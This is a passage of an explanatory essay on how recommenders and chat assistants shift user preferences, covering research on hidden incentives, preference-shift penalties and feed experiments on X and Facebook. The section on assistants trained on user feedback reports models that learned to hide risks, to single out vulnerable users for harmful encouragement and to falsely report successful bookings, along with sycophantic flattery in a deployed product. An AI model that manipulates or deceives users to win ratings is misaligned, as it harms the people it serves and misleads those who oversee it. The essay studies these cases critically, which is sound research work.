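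Both estimates also extrapolate from separate searches to a change that affects everybody. That extrapolation can fail even if nobody in the test influences anyone else. Suppose 1,000 drivers take a main road that always takes 20 minutes, and a side road takes 10 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for each driver on it. A navigation company that sends 10 randomly chosen drivers down the side road finds that they save 9.8 minutes each. If it then sends all 1,000, the trip takes 30 minutes, which is 10 minutes longer than on the main road. In search, a shop that drops one place on a few dozen people's screens has no reason to change its prices or stock. If it drops for everyone, it may have to change both, and later searchers will choose among different offers.

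## Recommender systems and changing preferences

The search experiment measured what people click on when a page changes. Over months, a recommender can also change what people like. Many companies train recommenders to maximise engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and other signs of interest. If training rewards engagement over a long period, a recommender can increase its reward by changing users' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

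Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the cooking videos a service shows her and 30% of the celebrity gossip. After three gossip videos she acquires a taste for gossip and clicks on 80% of it. Over n videos (n ≥ 3), cooking earns an average of 0.5n clicks, while gossip earns 0.9 + 0.8(n − 3). Cooking is ahead after three videos, by 1.5 clicks to 0.9, the two are level after five, and gossip is ahead after ten, by 6.5 to 5. A recommender that maximises the next click therefore shows her cooking, while one that maximises the next ten clicks shows her gossip. The second recommender changes her taste without being programmed to, because her taste is part of the environment that affects its reward.

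Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes are more valuable to a service than others. The service may have more content for those tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

We can't tell from the extra 1.5 clicks whether she is better off. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that a recommender with only behavioural data can't distinguish a video she likes from one that merely caught her eye. Behaviour is also a poor guide to second-order desires (desires about one's own desires), such as the wish to care less about gossip.

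### Hidden incentives

One obvious safeguard is to make the recommender myopic by training it only on the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether developers can rely on this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the algorithm learns to behave as though the incentive weren't there.

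They devised two small tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss in any single round, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average loss of 2 per round, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number reduces it to about 1.25.

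In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds 0.5 to its reward in the current round and subtracts 1 from its reward in the next. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should defect every time. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, so it fails the test.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests, but they often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still myopic, but one that happened to cooperate started the next round with an advantage, so it was more likely to be copied. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed even without population-based training. In three of five runs it cooperated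 80–90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Its simulated users become more interested in any topic it shows them, and they return more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift only when accuracy was above 60%.

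As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of any manipulation went to a competitor. This largely worked in the two tests but not in the news recommender.

These were very small programs, and the researchers built the drift into the simulated users. But companies also select among versions of their software. If a company keeps whichever version of a myopic recommender got the most clicks last month, it may be choosing the version that changed its users the most.

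### Simulating a recommender before its release

Carroll and colleagues don't try to hide the incentive. They predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences, then penalize the change. The prediction has four steps:

1. Collect records of past use. Each record contains the slates (lists of items) that a user saw and the item she chose from each.
2. Train a neural network to estimate her next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule that links them to choices, and adjust the network until the choices it predicts match the real ones.
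3. Let the new recommender pick a slate for a simulated user, and draw her choice from the network's prediction. Add both to her history and repeat.
4. Do this for many simulated users and average the results.

The assumed rule is that a user with preferences u chooses item x with a probability proportional to

P(x) · exp(β · u·x).

P(x) is the item's share of the slate, u·x is its value to her, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values.

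Since the simulated preferences respond to the new recommender, this is an adapted-policy counterfactual. A version of Lucas's objection applies, because the network was trained only on how people responded to older recommenders. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would help.

Users who know that a recommender may change them are harder to model. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, to keep their preferences from drifting. Suppose a user wants to click on 80% of the gossip she sees but makes herself skip half of those items, so the recommender records a click rate of 40%. Under Carroll and colleagues' choice rule, this rate would imply a weak taste for gossip, although her taste is strong and she is resisting it.

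### Two reference points

Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with two reference points. One is the user's initial preferences, u₀, which serve as the starting-state baseline. The other is her natural preference shift, which is how her preferences would change without a recommender steering them. Ideally, this would describe a person who could see and digest all the available content herself. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers approximate the shift with the preferences the user would develop under random recommendations, uₜʳ.

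For either reference, the deviation measure is

D = Σₜ E[uₜ·xₜ − uₜʳᵉᶠ·xₜ],

where xₜ is the item she chooses at step t under the recommender being tested. It compares how much she values what she consumed with how much she would have valued the same items under the reference preferences. In the gossip example, D is large because she now enjoys videos that would have left her cold.

The recommender's training then maximises the total over time of

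uₜ·xₜ + ν₁ · u₀·xₜ + ν₂ · uₜʳ·xₜ.

The experiments give all three terms equal weight, which is equivalent to using the impact penalty r − β · d with β = 1/3. Taking engagement and subtracting a third of each deviation gives a third of the sum of the three terms.

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so the experiment used simulated users. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130°. Their preferences gradually shifted towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy, while they tried not to give up too much of what they already liked. Their choices were most predictable near 270°, where a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, and used 7,500 to train the user model and the rest to check it. The scores below are averages over 1,000 trajectories. "Long-run"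 recommenders used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over all ten steps.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
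| Long-run, no penalty, trained on the user model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-run, penalty, trained on the user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

(The sums are those that Carroll and colleagues report, and differ from the row totals by up to 0.03.)

The long-run recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by moving nearly all users' preferences to the same region of the circle. The items these users chose had about zero value according to their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved users' preferences in the same direction, but less far.

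The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 when the recommender trained on the true simulated users, and from 3.36 to 15.52 when it trained on the learned user model. The sum consists of the same three terms that the penalised recommender was trained to maximise, so these gains show that the training worked, but we need another reason to believe that the users were better off. Engagement fell by 30% in the first case and by 14% in the second. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though it might matter to a company that depends on advertising revenue.

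The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but badly underestimated the harm. Among the recommenders trained on the model, the true difference between the sums with and without a penalty was 12.16, but the model's estimate was 7.98, about a third too low. The unpenalised recommender trained on true users was also scored by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. The model's estimate of that score was 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09.

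Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where a recommender that optimizes for the long run would gain by manipulating its users, so we can't infer from their experiment how often this happens in real services.

### What the reference points get wrong

Initial preferences are a poor standard for anyone who is learning. Suppose somebody takes up chess and watches videos about it for a year. An advanced video is worth 0.9 by her current preferences, 0.1 by her initial preferences, and 0.2 by the preferences she would have had after a year of random recommendations. A beginners' video is worth 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 by the same three measures. The values add up to 1.2 for the advanced video and 1.5 for the beginners' video, so the penalised recommender keeps showing her beginners' videos even though she now prefers advanced ones.

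The experiment contains a hint of this. Under the long-run recommender with the penalty, the items users chose scored 6.21 when judged by their initial preferences but 5.28 when judged by their actual ones. Their tastes had changed, and the recommender was still partly catering to the old ones. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system shouldn't try to keep people's preferences static, which is one reason they use several standards at once.

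Which preferences count as initial also depends on when the analyst starts measuring. If a service has been running for years, it has helped shape the preferences its users have today.

Random recommendations avoid some of these problems, but they also change users' preferences. Suppose a reader's interest in crime stories gradually moves towards the share of crime stories she sees. Her interest starts at 20%, and 70% of a news site's catalogue is about crime. Random recommendations would raise her interest to 70%. A recommender that matched her taste and kept showing 20% crime would leave her interest unchanged, but 50 percentage points from her "natural" preferences, meaning those she would have under random recommendations. The site could also move this reference point by buying more crime stories. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users who received random recommendations also drifted,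 in the opposite direction from those with the other recommenders.

Without a recommender, most people wouldn't get random recommendations. They might search for things, follow their friends' suggestions or stop using the service. These three alternatives could produce quite different preferences, and the best reference depends on which one the analyst wants to compare with the recommender.

### Removing the incentive

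Another approach lets preferences change but doesn't reward the recommender for changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this approach to "delicate" states. A state is delicate if it is hard to say what it should be and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. Political beliefs might be an example.

Let Z be the delicate state, and let ā be a default action. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, including any reward that it gets by changing Z. An agent with a path-specific objective instead picks the action *a* that maximises

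U(a, Z_ā),

the reward it would get from *a* if Z developed as it would have done under ā. In the cooking and gossip example, the recommender calculates as though the user will always click on 30% of gossip videos. The investment in her taste never pays off in this calculation, so cooking wins however far ahead the recommender looks.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 when clear and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person as still being on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path, because it still adapts to changes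 in the delicate state that it has no reason to cause.

The designers have to decide how Z would have developed. The paper suggests that they simulate a recommender they trust, apply a rule of thumb about how preferences usually change, or hold preferences fixed. The proposal that Kenton and colleagues criticised holds them fixed, because it rewards clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. Experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so the designers also need a simulator or further assumptions.

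The researchers tested all three methods in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and simulating a trusted recommender worked slightly better than the other two. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving learners between environments looked effective at first, but later led to more drift than no remedy, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

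Preferences still drifted under every method, even when the recommendations were random. A recommender can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of cooking videos, and each one she is shown makes her 1 percentage point more likely to click on the next. A recommender that ignores this effect will still show her cooking every time, because it predicts that she is most likely to click on cooking. After 30 videos, her click rate will have risen to 80%. A recommender designed to increase her taste for cooking would have shown her the same videos.

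Unintended influence on a person's preferences may be fine when it only affects their interest in cooking. Farquhar and colleagues give the more worrying example of a person who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. Their method is safe only if the delicate state, here the person's preferences, is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. One bad example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but they know of no good way to prove that a state is stable.

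### When the yardstick changes

To judge a recommender by a person's preferences, we have to choose which preferences to use, and from what time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies this choice using a model it calls a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The model has the usual states and actions, but its reward R_θ can change with θ, which stands for the person's whole state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions. The transition probabilities are T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the AI's action can change both the world and her mind.

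An ordinary decision process is the special case with only one θ. When there are several, the same action can score differently under each, and there may be no policy that is best under all of them.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and 100 by those of a conspiracy theorist. If we count doing nothing as 0 in both cases, three days give these totals:

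| Policy | Judged by Bob's original preferences | Judged by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show him theories every day | −300 | 300 |
| Never show him any | 0 | 0 |

The mathematics can't determine whether the original or the later Bob's judgement should count, so that has to be decided on other grounds. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but the same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise until a fitness app gets him to enjoy it, and many people would then side with the later man.

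The paper compares eight objectives. The third column shows what each would do over three days if Bob starts with his original preferences.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Choice for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Show | Rewards changes that pay off later |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Show | Ignores all earlier objections |
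| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Don't show | Can lock in his starting preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the AI | Don't show | Can't improve on what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the AI mustn't alter how they develop | Don't show | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, one step at a time | Don't show | Misses delayed harm |
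| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | The designers have to choose |
| ParetoUD | All that he could come to have | Don't show | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders that maximise long-run clicks come closest to real-time reward. Showing Bob the theories for three days earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the recommender gains overall despite his early objection. Under final reward, it gains from showing them for just one day, because he approves by evening.

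Optimizing Bob's initial reward protects him only because he starts out sensible. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would show him conspiracy theories every day, and if he recovered by chance, it would convert him again. Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial preferences persuades him to become a poet and then keeps him one, which loses him 10 units of reward per step. An AI with the natural-shifts objective does the same, because without the AI he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

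Changing how far ahead the AI looks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, and the AI can move him from the first to the second but not back. The paper proves that if he gives higher average rewards after the move than any policy could get from him before it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will move him once it looks far enough ahead. In the gossip example, that means more than five videos. But a short horizon encourages clickbait, which gets more clicks today and makes users trust the service less later. A far-sighted recommender would avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

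ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. It then rules out any policy if the person would rate another one higher in some of those states and lower in none. It permits influence that the person would welcome both before and after, such as a good teacher's. But an objection from a single state of mind is enough to block a policy, so ParetoUD could stop an AI from teaching Bob to check his sources because the conspiracy theorist he might become would object.

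Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that this rule would often recommend doing nothing. They would rather let an AI influence people within set limits. One limit is on conflict between layers of a person's preferences, such as short-term wants and lasting values. Another is on how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back from her final preferences. The second limit has the same weakness as final reward, since a converted Bob looks back with satisfaction. The limit on inner conflict may catch some of these cases, but somebody has to set the limits, and the paper doesn't test them on real people.

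### Assistants trained on user feedback

Chat assistants raise the same problem when developers train them on users' ratings. Users usually rate an answer after reading it, so the answer can affect the judgement they use to rate it. The paper on changing reward functions compares this to final reward. A system that learns each user's preferences separately would know more about how to influence that user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives gradually become the user's.

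In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. As in the gossip example, it gained by changing the person who would later judge it, and this took only two exchanges.

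In another setting, users talk to the model as if it were a therapist. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely change an average over all users.

The remedies were only partly effective. The researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where the assistant books tickets and the booking tool fails, this stopped the model from falsely telling users that the booking had succeeded, but the model began to talk them out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) often showed little change even in the most harmful models. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to rate bad behaviour highly, so the experiment shows what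 a model can learn from such ratings but not how often real users give them.

A milder version has happened in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior along with other changes. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a small trial liked the new version. The trial could not show how the flattery would affect users over several months.

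OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes a plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people eventually tire of, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But it could also strengthen the incentive to change users into people who stay satisfied. Whether it helps overall depends on which kind of influence is more common, and we can't determine that from ratings alone.

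In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead users to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer also didn't reliably give such answers lower scores, even though it was trained to promote helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues note that some people may simply want to defer to an AI, in which case the high ratings wouldn't be a mistake.

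In a small number of conversations, users had visibly been harmed. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant wrote, and many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of this second group expressed no regret and still held the beliefs. A later satisfaction survey would pick up the regretted messages, but it would record most of the users who had adopted conspiracy theories as satisfied.

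## Field experiments on users who have already adapted

Most experiments on how recommenders change preferences have used simulated users, but Gauthier and colleagues studied real users of X in the summer of 2023, when the site let people choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, hid some of those posts, reordered the rest and added posts from other accounts.

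The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they already used. Of these users, 76% had the algorithmic feed and 24% had the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them again. Both surveys were completed by 4,965 people. About half of them had to change feeds, so the study contains two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on for people who had it off and one on turning it off for people who had it on.

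### Both directions

These are the average results at the end, in percent:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
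| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to Republican issues, such as immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised opposition to the Trump investigations by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and negative views of Zelensky by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). An index of all the policy and current-events questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move a participant at the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

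Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, again in the conservative direction, and the reported p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. For Republican issues the change was 0.9 points, with an implied interval of −1.2 to 3.1. If switching off fully reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by 0.12. The result differs from that prediction by 0.14, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

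The accounts that people follow offer a better one. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. People who had the algorithm switched on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, and the conservative share of the accounts they followed rose by 0.17 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.31). People who had it switched off kept following much the same kinds of account.

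A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds, including the one they weren't using, so the researchers could see what someone with the algorithm on would have seen if they had turned it off that day. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in this chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or 60%, higher than for people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. The algorithm doesn't choose posts for the chronological feed, so the increase comes from what users did while the algorithm was on. This is the study's most direct measurement of persistence, although it covers only the minority who ran the extension (599 people at the final survey).

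### What each direction estimates

In the notation used earlier for the social network, c is what a recommender adds while it is running and h is the effect of what users have already learned from it. Let g be the effect of what newly exposed users learn in seven weeks, and k the part of h that wears off in seven weeks without the algorithm. The two experiments then estimate:

- switching on: c + g
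- switching off: −(c + k)

If the same values apply to both groups, c + g is 0.12 and c + k is close to zero. The simplest explanation is that c and k are both near zero. Nearly all of the algorithm's effect on attitudes would then come from what users learn, and little of it would wear off within seven weeks. A negative c could also cancel out a positive k, but that would be a coincidence.

Switching off resembles the stepwise baseline, because the comparison world keeps everything the algorithm has already caused. Switching on is closer to the inaction baseline, but it still doesn't compare users with people who never had the algorithm. X, then called Twitter, introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, and users had to opt out to get the chronological feed, so many in the chronological group had probably used the algorithmic feed before. Anything they had learned from it was present in both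 halves of that group and cancelled out.

Seven weeks may also be too short to show the full effect. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán notes that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period. People who switched the algorithm on did end up close to those who had used it all along (42.5% and 43.3% on Republican issues), as we would expect if most of the adaptation happens quickly. But the two groups contain different people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

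The Nature Asia press summary *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. No group in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The claim about attitudes combines results from two different groups, an effect in the group that switched the algorithm on and no effect in the group that switched it off.

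### Could the asymmetry have another cause?

The researchers randomised people's feeds during the study but not before it. Those who had previously chosen the chronological feed were on average 1.5 years older than those who had used the algorithmic one, and were more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). They may have been easier to influence. If so, switching off the algorithm could have had no effect on the others because it had never affected them.

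To check this, Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used these characteristics to predict each person's starting feed. The effects varied significantly with the actual starting feed but not with the predicted one. The recorded differences are therefore an unlikely cause of the asymmetry, but the researchers accept that unrecorded ones could matter. For example, someone with a strong desire for control might both choose the chronological feed and react differently when switched to an algorithmic one.

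Some participants also used the wrong feed. The extension showed that 89% of those who ran it were on their assigned feed, and 85% of all participants reported sticking to theirs always or most of the time. This would have weakened both measured effects, but not enough to hide one. If switching off really lowered the index by 0.12 and 15% of people in each half used the other feed, the measured effect would still be about −0.08, which is outside the interval. The researchers got similar results when they estimated the effects for people who complied.

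People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers calculated how far the results could shift if the missing people had been unusually conservative or unusually liberal, and concluded that dropouts didn't explain the findings.

Partisanship and affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters compared with one's own) barely changed. The combined measure moved by −0.004 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on and by 0.002 when it was switched off. Persistence can't explain this, because a lasting effect would have appeared among people whose algorithm was switched on. The effects on other attitudes came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

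Existing users' affective polarisation can still respond to a change in their feed, however, if the change targets the right posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed it by moving hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds on X.

### The Meta experiment of 2020

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers on the X study, told PsyPost (2026) that earlier work had only tested switching the algorithm off for people who might have used it for years. The best-known example took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds. They left a random half on the usual algorithmic feed and gave the others a chronological one for three months.

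NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarises the results. People in the algorithmic group spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those in the chronological group spent 37% more, so the change cut time on the platforms by about a fifth. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts. Yet it had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

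The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they didn't know why. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, or that people also get information elsewhere. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports the researchers' further caveat that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so posts the algorithm showed those friends could reach participants through them.

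In the notation above, the Meta experiment estimated −(c + k), with three months for old learning to wear off. As with the warehouse robot, a result near zero could mean either no influence or a permanent one. The X experiment makes a permanent influence more credible for views on policy and current events, but not for affective polarisation, one of the Meta study's main outcomes, because switching the algorithm on at X didn't change that either. The two platforms also work differently, since X users can easily follow an activist the algorithm has shown them, whereas much of a Facebook feed comes from friends and groups.

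A related experiment changed what people saw without removing the algorithm. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for a random half of 23,377 Facebook users. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They acknowledge that the design can't capture the effects of earlier use, and that showing people less like-minded content might reduce polarisation by less than showing them more would increase it.

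They did look for one sign of past influence, by testing whether the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, and found no evidence that it did. This counts against influence that builds up slowly over many years. But if users adapt within a couple of months, as they may have on X, almost everyone in the sample had already adapted and the test wouldn't detect that influence.

Small effects on individuals could still add up. The blogger tecunningham (2023) notes that the Meta experiments changed one person's feed at a time, measured affective polarisation after about six weeks, and ruled out effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. The blogger estimates that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger with longer exposure and the influence of friends and family, though this multiplier is a rough guess. That would allow for up to 0.6 standard deviations, compared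 with a national increase of 1.1 over 40 years. The blogger still concludes that social media probably isn't the main cause of the increase, because polarisation had already been rising for 20 years before social media existed and rose fastest among groups that used the internet least.

### Randomising exposure and withdrawal

A cleaner experiment would begin with new users, as Nyhan and colleagues recommend, and randomise both their first exposure and its removal. It would need at least three groups: a "never" group that doesn't get the system, an "always" group that has it throughout, and a "withdrawn" group that loses it partway through. Comparing "withdrawn" with "never" measures the effect that persists after removal, and comparing "always" with "withdrawn" measures what continued access adds.

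Suppose a firm tests a chat assistant on trainee accountants this way. After three months it withdraws the assistant from one group, then gives everyone the same set of cases. The "never" group solves 60% of them, the "always" group 75% and the "withdrawn" group 52%. Access to the assistant raises the score of people who are used to it by 75 − 52 = 23 percentage points, but relying on it has reduced their own skill by 60 − 52 = 8 points. The assistant's total effect is therefore a gain of 15 points. An experiment that only took the assistant away from existing users would measure the 23-point difference but not the loss of skill.

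Testing the "withdrawn" group again later would show whether the 8 points come back. A single test on the day of withdrawal can't distinguish trainees who are briefly out of practice from trainees who never learned the work. The firm also has to follow up with anyone who drops out because they lost the assistant, since those who depended on it most may be the first to leave.

This design is harder to apply to a feed that hundreds of millions of people already use. New users in the "never" group would still read posts from people whose feeds use the algorithm. They would also differ from the people who joined ten years ago, so the experiment couldn't measure how the algorithm affected those earlier users.

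### When users affect each other

All of these experiments assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which feed another person gets. Statisticians call it interference when this assumption fails. On a social platform, interference can happen through other people or through the data the algorithm learns from.

Interference between the X experiment's groups was probably small, because its 4,965 participants are a tiny fraction of the platform's users. But for the same reason, the experiment couldn't show what would happen if X removed the algorithm for everyone. Activists would then lose an audience and might post differently or leave. The experiment therefore lets participants adapt for seven weeks while holding everyone else's policies fixed.

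Companies that test algorithms on larger groups also run into interference through training data. If both versions learn from the same pool of clicks, each benefits from what the other has discovered. Write Y(z, d) for a user's outcome under algorithm z (1 for new, 0 for old) when the algorithms have training data d. The effect of full deployment is

Y(1, d₁) − Y(0, d₀),

where d₁ is the data that would exist if everyone had the new algorithm and d₀ the data if nobody did. An ordinary test instead measures Y(1, d) − Y(0, d), where d is a mixture of the two. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines its target in the same way, as the difference between giving everyone the new algorithm and giving everyone the old one.

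For example, a video service tests an algorithm that promotes new videos. Under the old algorithm, users watch 10 new videos a month. The new one directly adds 2. It also collects data on which new videos are good, which adds up to 4 more under either algorithm, in proportion to how many users supply such data. If half of all users get the new algorithm, the results depend on the design of the test:

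| Design | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has it, compared with no one | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Random users, shared data | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Random users, separate data | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Random clusters, with 90% of learning inside each cluster | 15.8 | 10.2 | 5.6 |

With shared data, the test measures only a third of the true effect, because the old algorithm also learns which new videos are good. Separating the data stops this, but the new algorithm then learns from half as many users as it would after full deployment. Clusters work best here because users learn mostly from others with the same algorithm.

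These calculations follow a model from *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items over 100 periods. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated by a factor of nearly ten how often users would take up an algorithm's suggestions. Three remedies reduced the error: clustering, separating the training data, and splitting the catalogue so that each group of users could see only its own half of the items. In the main comparison, splitting the catalogue reduced the error most and clustering least, the opposite of what one might expect from the invented numbers above. But clustering didn't add new errors by depriving the algorithms of data or items.

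For evidence from a real service, Brennan and colleagues examined a large recommender that had promoted recently published content in a random 25% of countries. In the remaining countries, people watched more recent content if their tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries, as one would expect if data had leaked from the treated countries. Within the treated countries, there was almost no such relationship. Brennan and colleagues don't present these correlations between countries as rigorous proof, and the correlations don't show how large the error was.

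Interference can make an effect look too large as well as too small. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which analyses a week-long platform experiment, treats its estimates as lower bounds because shared data would have made the control group more like the treated group. That is reasonable when the new algorithm supplies the useful data, as in the video example. But a new algorithm that shows only items already known to be popular might rely on the old one to find them. It would then do worse once the old algorithm was gone, so the test would overstate its value.

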